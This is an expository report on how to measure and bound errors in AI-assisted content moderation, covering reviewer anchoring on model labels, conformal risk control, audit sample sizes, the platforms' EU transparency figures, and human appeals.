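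Experts may resist a model's suggestions better than crowdworkers do, but the evidence is limited. In *MAVEN*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,157 news and social media items with images and text. Three vision-language models scored how far each item supported or violated six values, such as peace and freedom. Eight people, six of them subject experts, then checked every item and changed 15.6% of the scores. The share changed ranged from 3.9% for democracy to 25.1% for peace.

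These experts clearly did more than approve the models' answers. But the figure does not measure how many errors they missed, and no comparable group of experts scored the items from scratch.

### Testing a model on its own labels

A model has an advantage in any test that uses labels it proposed. Every time a reviewer overlooks one of its errors, the error becomes the reference label and the test counts it as correct. The model's measured accuracy is the share of its labels that reviewers left alone:

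$$1 - \left[ec + (1-e)f\right]$$

Less careful review raises the model's measured score. In the running example, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 92.2%. It would score 95.1% if reviewers caught only 31% of its errors, and 100% if they approved everything without looking.

The test also puts competing models at a disadvantage. A second model that is also right 90% of the time, but makes its errors independently of the first, would score only 85.4% against the reviewed labels from the running example. A platform that compared the two would conclude that its current model was almost seven points better, even though they were equally accurate.

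The MIT experiment measured a much larger effect, with GPT-4's F1 rising from 0.47 to 0.79. Zhao and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Doubao-Seed-1.6-V, GLM-4.5V and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the original scores and then took the top three places among 13 existing models on the main measure of agreement. GPT-5 beat two of them on another measure. The three models may be good at the task, but this test can't separate skill from the advantage of having proposed the scores.

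The same caution applies to CoPE's high accuracy. Most of its test labels came from the same process as its training labels, so the results partly measure how well CoPE reproduces the output of a tool that runs on GPT-4.

### Blind labels, planted errors and separate raters

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of posts without seeing the model's labels. Comparing these blind labels with the model's estimates $e$, and comparing them with the reviewed labels estimates the error left after review. Blind labels contain mistakes too, so several people should judge each post, and experts should settle disagreements.

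Blind labelling takes longer, but not prohibitively so. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, two annotators took about 50% longer when they could not see the model's labels. Agreement had been between 70% and 80% and fell only slightly, so the team went back to showing the labels. However, a test with two people and 40 texts is too small to rule out that seeing the labels substantially influenced the annotators. A platform could still show annotators the model's labels for most of its training data and use blind labelling only for a sample and for its test set.

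The blind raters should also be new to the posts. Zhao and colleagues had all eight of their reviewers score 600 items again without seeing the models' scores, and they agreed exactly on about 85% of the scores. But they had already checked and discussed those items, so they may have remembered earlier decisions. The published figures also measure how well the reviewers agreed with each other, not how well their blind scores matched the final ones.

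*RuleSafe-VL* has a stronger check, in which two experts completed the same tasks as the models under test on 450 cases. They had taken no part in the final decisions on those cases. Their average F1 against the reference labels was between 87% and 92%, depending on the task. This suggests that the model proposals had not moved the reference labels far from what experts would decide independently.

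Separate raters can also help distinguish a model's mistakes from the difficulty of the task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, gave the model's instructions to two people who had not helped create the reference labels. If qualified people often disagree with those labels too, some of the model's disagreements are due to the difficulty of the task. The method divides the model's error in proportion to the two error rates. For example, if the model differs from the reference on 20% of items and people differ on 10%, the method attributes a third of the model's error to the task and two thirds to the model.

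That division is only a rule of thumb. If people and the model each differed from the reference on 10% of items, the method would attribute half of the model's error to the model itself, even though the model did as well as the people. The comparison with fresh raters is useful even without the formula. Xu and colleagues tested the method on educational tasks, not moderation.

A platform can measure its reviewers directly by planting errors. It takes posts with well-established labels, attaches wrong labels to some and right ones to others, and mixes them into the normal work. The share of wrong labels that reviewers correct estimates $c$, and the share of right labels that they change estimates $f$. With $e$ taken from blind labels, the formula gives the remaining error.

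The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. If the emissions study had planted only altered numbers, it would have reported a catch rate of 82% and left out the errors that most participants missed. A platform should plant errors like those that blind labelling uncovers, such as a shelter's adoption post labelled as an illegal sale, and report a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

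## Thresholds, audits and what statistics can guarantee

A platform can use labels it trusts to choose the score at which its system acts and to limit how often the system is wrong. These limits are mathematically sound, but each covers one kind of error and depends on assumptions about the labels and future posts.

### Meeting a precision target

Suppose a platform wants at least 90% of its automatic removals to be correct. It takes a random sample of recent posts that scored 0.85 or more, none of them used in training, and asks people to label them. It then counts the mistakes above each of several possible thresholds.

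| Threshold | Posts above it | Permitted posts among them | Precision in the sample | Lower limit on precision (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 98.0% | 93.8% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 24 | 92.0% | 88.9% |
| 0.85 | 400 | 38 | 90.5% | 87.7% |

A threshold of 0.85 removes the most violations while still meeting the target in the sample, but it may have met the target there by chance. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) shows that when a threshold is chosen this way, the risk of missing the target grows with the number of thresholds considered, since each additional one could be a bad threshold that meets the target in the sample by chance.

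The last column gives a lower limit on precision that allows for chance. If the true precision were below this limit, a sample with so few mistakes would turn up less than 5% of the time. To use these limits safely, the platform sets its list of thresholds in advance, tests the strictest first and moves down until one fails. Here 0.90 fails, so the platform uses 0.95. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes by luck, and the probability of that is at most 5%, however long the list is.

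### Allow, review or remove

Most platforms need two thresholds, because they send posts with intermediate scores to people. Let $p$ be the probability that a post breaks the rules, $C_m$ the cost of a missed violation, $C_w$ the cost of a wrong removal and $C_h$ the cost of a human review. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of $C_m p$, and removing it costs $C_w(1-p)$. If reviewers always decide correctly, a review is the cheapest option when

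$$\frac{C_h}{C_m} < p < 1-\frac{C_h}{C_w}$$

If a platform assigns a loss of 10 to a missed violation, 5 to a wrong removal and 1 to a review, it should allow posts whose probability of violating the rules is below 0.1, remove those above 0.8 and send the rest to human reviewers.

This works only if the score is a real probability. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments, each labelled by several people. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of the raters had called it toxic. Correcting the scores against human labels reduced the average gap on ordinary traffic from 0.33 to 0.13.

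The best way to choose posts for review also depends on what the review is for. To find the comments that divided raters most, Yadav asked the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat or an insult, and measured how uncertain the answers were. Ranking by this uncertainty placed a disputed comment above an undisputed one 75% of the time, compared with 46% for the model's confidence, which was no better than chance. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the figures were much closer, at 61% and 56%. The model's confidence was better, however, at predicting which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes.

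A platform that can't assign numerical weights to its mistakes can set limits on error rates instead. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) looked for the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest texts to human reviewers while allowing at most 5% of hateful texts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. On 738 English texts, the best pair was 0.031 and 0.80. On 3,017 new English texts, the system allowed 4.0% of hateful texts, flagged 6.9% of harmless ones and sent 13.8% of all texts to reviewers. Both error rates stayed within the limits, but the method doesn't guarantee that they will.

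### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control does give such an assurance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, designed it for any model with a setting $\lambda$ that makes it more or less cautious. The method needs $n$ labelled calibration posts and a loss for each post that never increases as $\lambda$ rises. Write $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ for the average loss on those posts and $B$ for the largest possible loss. The platform chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

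$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The expected loss on the next post is then at most $\alpha$. The second term allows for the next post having the worst possible loss.

Suppose a platform wants to miss at most 5% of violations. It collects 99 violating posts and counts a loss of 1 for each that scores below the threshold and 0 for the others. A lower threshold is more cautious. With $k$ misses, the condition becomes $(k+1)/100 \le 0.05$, so the platform can accept up to four misses. It sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores.

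The proof for this case assumes that the 99 posts and the next violating post are exchangeable, which means that every order in which the 100 posts could have arrived is equally likely. The new post's score is then equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. The system misses the post only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the threshold may then be so low that the system flags a huge number of permitted posts.

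The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the platform might have drawn, as well as over new posts. With 99 calibration posts, there is about a 45% chance that the chosen threshold misses more than 5% of violations, and a 9% chance that it misses more than 8%. Larger calibration sets make the miss rate vary less. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the share of abnormal tissue missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

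A platform can limit wrong flags in the same way by calibrating an upper threshold on permitted posts. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 0.1%, it needs at least 999 permitted posts, even if the system flags none of them. The basic method can't guarantee a level of precision, because lowering a threshold can either raise or lower precision. When a loss can move in either direction as the threshold changes, it can exceed the intended limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these cases, provided that leaving out one calibration post barely changes the chosen setting.

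### Passing uncertain cases on

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, bound the error on only those cases that a model decides by itself. The model gives a verdict $f(x)$ when its confidence $c(x)$ is at least $\lambda$, and otherwise passes the case on. They choose $\lambda$ by testing thresholds from the strictest down, as in the precision example, so that

$$P\left[f(x)=y_{\text{human}}\mid c(x)\ge\lambda\right]\ge 1-\alpha$$

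holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set. This is a stronger promise than an average over calibration sets, because the platform can have a stated level of confidence in the particular threshold it uses.

Their experiments tested judgements of AI-written text, not moderation. In one, models had to pick the better of two summaries and match the choice of most human raters at least 90% of the time. A small model judged first and passed uncertain cases to a larger one, which could pass them to GPT-4. To measure confidence, the researchers prompted each model five times with example judgements from different people and averaged the answers. They used 500 calibration cases, set $\delta$ at 10% and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits.

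The system decided 56% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of the splits. GPT-4 alone met the target in only 42% of the splits when every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 was accepted. The lowest threshold that met the target in the calibration set, the tempting choice in the precision example, met it in 47.5% of the splits.

In moderation, the bound should cover removals separately. Violations are rare, so a model that labels every post as permitted could otherwise meet a 95% agreement target.

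*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) applies conformal prediction to moderation. This method, a close relative of conformal risk control, returns a set of possible labels. If the set for a comment contains both "toxic" and "non-toxic", the comment can go to a moderator. The system also predicts how much people would disagree about a comment, and moderators set the level of disagreement that triggers a review.

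A 95% guarantee means that these sets contain the correct label for 95% of all comments, but the rate can be lower among comments the model labels without human review. Suppose 60% of comments get both labels and go to human reviewers. Those sets always contain the correct label, so all the errors fall among the other 40% of comments, and up to 12.5% of the automatic decisions could be wrong.

Other systems send cases to human reviewers without any statistical guarantee. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues trained a second model to predict when a moderation model was wrong, then chose the threshold that minimised cost on held-out data. One of their tests used 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. With GPT-4o mini as the moderator, they report that costs on the test videos fell from $42 without human review to $22 when people reviewed 80 of them.

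That saving appears to be an accounting error, because the cost formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice. The paper sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 times that of an undetected mistake, so the 80 reviews alone would cost about $48, more than leaving all 45 mistakes in the test set undetected.

### What a clean audit proves

An audit measures a system that is already running. The platform draws a random sample of its decisions and has people judge them again. Suppose they find no errors in $n$ removals. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

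$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of 3,000 removals finds no errors, the error rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 1,000 wrong removals in a million. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take a sample of 30,000 with no errors. One error among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

The system's true error rate must also be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate were 0.05%, a sample of 3,000 would be free of errors only 22% of the time.

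The result of an audit depends on who bears the burden of proof as well as on the sample size. A small audit makes it hard to prove either that a system meets its target or that it misses it. If reviewers find three errors in 100 removals, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so a platform with a 1% target could truthfully report that the audit did not show a breach. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that the company being audited usually controls the sample size, the confidence level and the categories, and argues that someone outside the company should fix these in advance.

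### Why missed violations cost more to count

Auditing removals takes relatively little human review because every sampled post counts toward the estimate of precision. To measure recall, people have to look for violations among the posts the system left up, where violations are rare. In the worked example with a million posts, the system flagged 9,000 violations and missed 1,000, which left about one violation in every 1,000 unflagged posts.

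| Unflagged posts read | Violations found (expected) | Plausible range for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 76% to 98% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 88% to 92% |

At 30 seconds per post, reading 100,000 posts would take more than 800 hours. A smaller sample of 3,000 would take 25 hours, but the result would be too imprecise to show whether the system misses one violation in 50 or almost one in four.

Researchers face the same problem. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility towards AI on Reddit, people labelled a general sample of posts and judged only seven of them (1.8%) toxic, so the study's corrected estimates have wide margins of error.

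A platform can save work by sampling posts with higher scores more often and giving those posts less weight in the total. This helps if most missed violations score just below the threshold. If many score near zero, they will rarely appear in the sample, and each one that does will have a large weight and make the estimate unstable.

Existing records can also show that a system makes too many errors, without a new sample. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that makes a million removals, aims for at most 3% to be wrong and reverses 47,000 after appeals. If the reviewers had the same evidence and applied the same standard, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, however few users appealed. Even if a third of those reversals were mistaken, the platform would still have missed its target.

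User reports can similarly set an upper limit on recall. If 140,000 reports led the platform to remove violations it had previously left up, recall was at most about 88%, provided the million removals include every violation the platform removed in that category. These checks give only upper limits, because a low number of reversals or confirmed reports may just mean that few people complained.

### When the assumptions fail

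All the sample-based limits depend on the reference labels being correct. If auditors overlook 40% of wrong removals, an audit of 3,000 removals that finds no errors puts the true error rate below about 0.17%, not 0.1%. Auditors can also mistake permitted posts for violations, which inflates the count in an audit of unflagged posts. If they did this with one permitted post in 500, then among 100,000 unflagged posts containing 100 real violations they would report about 200 false ones as well, and the platform would think it had missed three times as many violations as it really had. Having several people check every reported violation would remove many of these mistakes. But neither repeated checks nor a larger sample would help if the model, the moderators and the auditors had all learned the same misreading of a rule, because they would agree on the wrong answer.

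The limits also assume that new posts resemble the sample. Suppose a platform calibrates its system to miss 5% of violations, and then a new kind of violation comes to make up a tenth of the total. If the model misses all of the new kind, its overall miss rate rises to 14.5%. *DriftGuard* (2026) warns that such changes can occur in small pockets, such as new coded language, while the text as a whole changes little. If a platform knows how its traffic has changed, Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to give more weight to calibration posts that resemble the new mix, but this doesn't help with a kind of post that the calibration set lacks. Calibration posts, like test posts, also need new labels when the rules change.

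A change of language can push an error rate above its limit. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues used software to rewrite their English test texts in a mixture of Tamil and English, and kept the same thresholds. The share of harmless texts flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%, just above the 10% limit, and the share sent to people more than doubled, to 29.7%. The system let through less hate than before, so anyone checking only for missed hate would have seen an improvement. With another detector, the share of harmless texts flagged rose from 2.9% to 43.6%.

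A system's average error rate can stay within its limit while the rate for one group is far above it. If 95% of violating posts are in one language, a system that misses 3% of those and 43% of the rest has an overall miss rate of 5%. Performance can vary just as much between categories of harm. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports a precision of 94% for Bluesky's nudity labels but 51% for "rude", though people also disagree more about what is rude.

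Separate limits for each group solve this but require checking more removals. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% in each of 20 languages takes 20 error-free samples of 3,000 removals each, or 60,000 in all. If each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong is about 64%. The platform would need even larger samples to be 95% confident in all 20 limits at once.

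When a dealer rewrites his advertisement after each removal, his posts are not random draws from the traffic the platform used for calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues can extend their bound to cover the worst alteration of a post, but only among alterations specified in advance.

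## Error rates that platforms report

Large platforms in the European Union must publish error rates for their automated moderation. These rates cover live systems, which outside researchers can rarely test. Most of the reported rates are low, but the platforms calculated them differently, so a lower rate does not always mean better moderation.

### What the law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to report on their moderation at least once a year. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists what they must report, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down their accuracy figures by official EU language.

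At first, companies used different indicators. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gave an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For the same six months, TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%. The two companies may have counted different things, so readers cannot conclude from these rates that Meta made five times as many errors.

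Since July 2025, platforms have had to use common templates with fixed reporting periods, standard categories of harm and machine-readable files. The templates include fields for accuracy, precision and recall, overall and for each of the 24 official EU languages. Recall matters most here because it reflects violations that the system missed, which an overturn rate does not.

The first reports in this format came out in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked eight platforms' reports and found problems in all of them. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, but X covered only seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, so readers can't tell, for example, whether a system works worse in Dutch than in French in Belgium.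 Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts.

### What five companies reported

The table gives the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. "Actions" are measures that a platform took in the EU on its own initiative against breaches of its rules. The last column is estimated from the three before it, as explained below.

| Platform | Actions, July–December 2025 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among tested posts |
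|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 100% (rounded) | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube, users' content | 30.0 million | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.3 million | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| X | 20.9 million | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
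| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

Even the number of actions is uncertain. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports about 112 million TikTok removals in the same period, 93.8% of them automated. That figure can be consistent with 259 million actions, because TikTok often limits who can see a post instead of removing it. Such limits made up just over half of its actions, according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the same reports. But the Danish study also counts 293,050 TikTok actions per million users a month, or about 314 million over six months, although its counts for the other seven platforms closely match those of Trujillo and colleagues. TikTok filed only 169 million records in the EU's public database, where platforms must record each decision.

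Changes in what a platform counts can also look like changes in its moderation. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million items, 94.1% of them automatically (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The number rose at least partly because TikTok had started to include comments.

The table omits the share of automated actions because some companies reported it inconsistently. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked none of their database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, although the same records show that X acted on almost every post the day it was published.

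An overall share can also hide large differences between types of violation. Automation made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. The share was 99% for spam, which made up almost half of these removals, but only 15% for bullying and harassment.

### Which posts the platforms tested

If accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $r$ come from the same test, they determine what share $\pi$ of the tested posts broke the rules:

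$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-r) + r\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)}$$

Dividing the share of posts with a wrong verdict by the number of wrong verdicts per violating post (missed violations plus wrong flags) gives the share of posts that violate the rules. For X, that is 0.0116 divided by 0.0155, or 75%. Violations are far less common than that in ordinary traffic, so X's figures almost certainly don't come from a random sample of posts.

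TikTok's figures imply that about 96% of the tested posts were violations. Its recall is 93.8%, exactly the share of its removals that were automated. The simplest explanation is that TikTok treated the posts it had removed as the full set of violations and counted those removed by people as the software's misses. If so, its precision of 97.6% is still useful, because it means that TikTok later confirmed that share of its automated decisions. But its recall leaves out every violation that neither software nor people found. Recall calculated this way could be high even on a platform like Bluesky, whose own moderation missed most of the violations in a random sample.

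YouTube's figures for user content imply that 1.1% of the tested posts broke the rules, which is plausible for live traffic. At that rate, a system that flagged nothing would match the reported accuracy of 98.9%. The reported recall of 0.15% means the system missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violations.

A recall of 0.15% is hard to reconcile with YouTube's other numbers. If automation took all 30 million actions and 86% were correct, it found about 26 million violations. At that recall, there would have been about 17 billion violations in six months, or 36 for each of YouTube's 479 million monthly users in the EU. The recall figure therefore probably covers something narrower than YouTube's whole system, or is wrong.

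Snapchat's figures for precision (94%), recall (95%) and accuracy (84%) can't all come from the same set of posts, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 90% or higher. The figures may be averages over different countries or kinds of content. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) also has a second version, released on 1 April, and Trujillo and colleagues don't say which version they used.

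Facebook and Instagram have some of the lowest recall figures in the table, but their figures may be among the most informative. Their results are consistent with a test in which violations were about as rare as in live traffic. A platform that checks ordinary posts for missed violations will usually report lower recall than one that counts only the violations it already knows about.

### One system, three error rates

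Suppose a platform's model judges 100,000 posts that an earlier filter has passed on, and removes 20,000 of them. Users appeal against 5,000 removals, and the platform reverses 1,000. It could truthfully publish any of these error rates:

| What the platform divides by | Calculation | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All posts the model judged | 1,000 / 100,000 | 1% |
| Posts it removed | 1,000 / 20,000 | 5% |
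| Removals that users appealed against | 1,000 / 5,000 | 20% |

All three rates count only the mistakes that appeals uncovered, so none of them is the system's real error rate. Suppose a check of the other 15,000 removals found 600 more wrong ones. The error rate among removals would rise from 5% to 8%. If the model had also left up 2,000 violations, it would have made 3,600 mistakes in all, or 3.6% of its verdicts. Its precision would be 92% and its recall 90%.

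Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 show the same effect in practice:

| Reason for removal | Removals | Complaints | Posts restored after a complaint | As a share of complaints | As a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

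(The shares are approximate because some complaints and restorations concern earlier removals.)

Successful complaints made up the same share of Facebook's removals for cybersecurity as for hateful conduct. But people complained far less often about cybersecurity removals, with about one complaint for every 38 removals, compared with one for every five for hateful conduct. If Facebook published only the share of complaints that succeeded, its cybersecurity enforcement would therefore seem about eight times as bad. These figures can't show whether the people who didn't complain accepted the decision, didn't notice it or saw no point in appealing.

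*DSA appeals do they work* (Maynard) calculates that large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions contested in the DSA's first two years. These figures are not error rates for all moderation decisions, because people with a strong case are probably more likely to complain. The platforms also judged these complaints themselves, unlike disputes that go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

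Meta's overturn rate is the share of all automated actions that were later reversed, so it still depends on someone noticing the mistake. Meta acknowledges that some errors never lead to a restored post and that some posts are restored for reasons other than error. The rate for ordinary Facebook posts ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. Every language was above the headline rate of 4.1%, so the headline can't be an average of the language rates. It also covers Instagram and probably includes other kinds of action, such as closing accounts. Facebook automatically closed over 105 million accounts in those six months, so a low reversal rate for accounts could hide a much higher one for posts.

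A company can measure precision without relying on appeals if it checks a random sample of its removals, but its own staff usually decide which removals were correct. Meta audits samples of decisions by software and reviewers against its own expectations for enforcement. X lets some models act without review on the basis of their "historical accuracy", according to its *DSA Transparency Report*. Such checks measure how consistently a company applies its own reading of its rules.

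### Comparing platforms

Reported precision is highest for X and lowest for YouTube's moderation of users' content, but the figures do not support ranking the platforms. Although the templates give the figures the same names, each company applied its own rules, relied on its own judgements and tested a different mix of posts.

Facebook and Instagram are the best platforms to compare because they share moderation guidelines, procedures and staff, and both seem to have measured recall on posts that resemble live traffic. Instagram's higher recall, 73% compared with 52%, is therefore some evidence that its automation finds a larger share of violations, although the types of violation may differ between the two platforms.

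The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) claims only that people can now easily compare the number of decisions in areas such as scams and the protection of minors. Even that is doubtful for some platforms, because in the Danish study about 240 million decisions were in vague "other" categories, including 91% of Snapchat's and 70% of Facebook's. A high count also doesn't show whether moderation is good or bad. Pinterest took 35 times as many actions per user as YouTube, which may be because it has stricter rules, more violations or more wrong flags.

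Comparing one platform's figures over time works better, provided the method stays the same. Meta publishes a global figure for the share of all its removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it reported around 91% and 92%, which suggests a real improvement on Instagram. These figures aren't comparable with the 96% and 97% in the EU reports, which cover only automated moderation in one region. TikTok's change from 99.2% "accuracy" to 97.6% precision doesn't show that its moderation got worse, because TikTok had begun to count comments and may have changed its calculation.

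### Models and people on the same videos

Models and people can be compared only if they judge the same material. Meta has said that new models beat its reviewers at spotting celebrity impersonation in one test, but it gave no error rates. *AI vs. Human Moderators*, an August 2025 study by researchers at the brand-safety company Zefr, reports error rates and costs. It used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, in about a dozen languages. Professional reviewers had judged whether each video contained material that some advertisers avoid. One third of the videos were used to test for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, another third for death, injury and military conflict, and the rest for children's content.

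The models received each video's title, description and thumbnail, and a transcript of its first minute. Gemini also received the video itself, while GPT and Llama received still frames. The models answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" put the video in the category.

| Who or what judged the videos | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for all videos |
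|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

The Gemini models found nearly as many of the risky videos as people did, or slightly more, but wrongly flagged many more harmless ones. GPT-4o made fewer false alarms but missed 36% of the videos about death, injury and conflict. Single words caused some mistakes. Two models associated a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer" with drugs, and all six flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table doesn't show how current models compare with people.

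The study compares models with each other more reliably than it compares models with people. The human reviewers produced the reference labels, and a senior colleague then checked a sample of their work, so the reviewers' score of 0.98 measures how rarely the colleague overruled them. In one case, all the models correctly identified a video about a fictional serial killer as involving death, and the colleague corrected the reviewer who had missed it. In videos the colleague did not check, such a mistake would have counted against the models instead. A fairer test would score a second group of reviewers who had not seen the existing labels.

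The difference in false alarms is probably too large for this to explain fully. About 55% of the videos were risky, which makes every precision figure higher than it would be in ordinary traffic. The published figures imply that people wrongly flagged about 2.4% of harmless videos and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite about 17%. If only 1% of videos were risky and these rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 29% for people and 5% for Flash-Lite.

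A model with that many false alarms could still save money if it were used to choose which videos people check. The study's costs come to about 65 cents per video for a person and less than two cents for Flash-Lite. Out of 1,000 videos, the model would flag about 180 for human review. The total cost would be about $136, compared with $649 if people watched everything. The combined system would catch about 92% of the risky videos if reviewers still recognised 97% of those they received.

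## Human review and appeals in live systems

Sending flagged posts to human reviewers reduces errors only if the reviewers can overrule the model in practice. They may be able to do so before the platform acts, after it acts, when the user appeals, or as members of a body outside the company. Users lose more when reviewers step in later.

### Where people still decide

Review before an action protects users best, but platforms mostly reserve it for uncertain scores, user reports and a few protected accounts. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes a ban that followed user reports. Two users reported an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. A human reviewer found that the picture broke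 Meta's rule on dangerous organisations before Meta disabled the account, so a ban is not in itself evidence of an automated decision. Meta would have removed the same image from an ordinary post as a violation, but it took the profile picture as a sign of what the whole account was for.

In other cases the software acts first and a person checks soon afterwards. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports an example from Brazil's presidential election in October 2026. Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the two campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This limits how long a mistake lasts, but only for accounts that someone has chosen to cover. Random audits also come after the action, and they correct very little because an audit of 3,000 removals out of a million can lead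 to at most 3,000 reversals.

Appeals can cover any removal, but only if the user complains. Outside bodies review cases last, when the post may no longer matter, and some of them can't force the platform to act.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a platform has removed the shelter volunteer's puppy post as an illegal sale. To correct the mistake, a reviewer needs to see the photograph and caption, and to know that she volunteers at a registered shelter, which neither of them shows. If the appeal form has only an "I disagree" button, the reviewer has the same information as the model and will probably reach the same wrong verdict.

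The reviewer also needs to know which rule the system applied. She should check the exception for shelters if it was the rule on animal sales, or whether the shelter exists if it was a rule on fraud. It helps if she forms her own view before seeing the model's verdict, since suggestions sway people.

Checking a shelter's registration takes time. If 50 reviewers work seven hours each and handle 10,000 appeals a day, they have about two minutes per appeal. If a model then takes over the easier half of the appeals and the platform halves the team, reviewers still have about two minutes per appeal, but the remaining appeals need five minutes each.

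Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to undo everything that followed from the mistake. Restoring the puppy post is not enough if the volunteer's account still has a strike (a recorded violation that counts towards a ban) or has already been closed. The platform should also report the wrong label to the people who train the model, or the next shelter will have the same problem.

### Meta's move to language models

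Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement "over the next few years", but only after each had consistently outperformed existing methods, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. It argued that AI suits repetitive reviews of graphic material, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing tactics. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Humans would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

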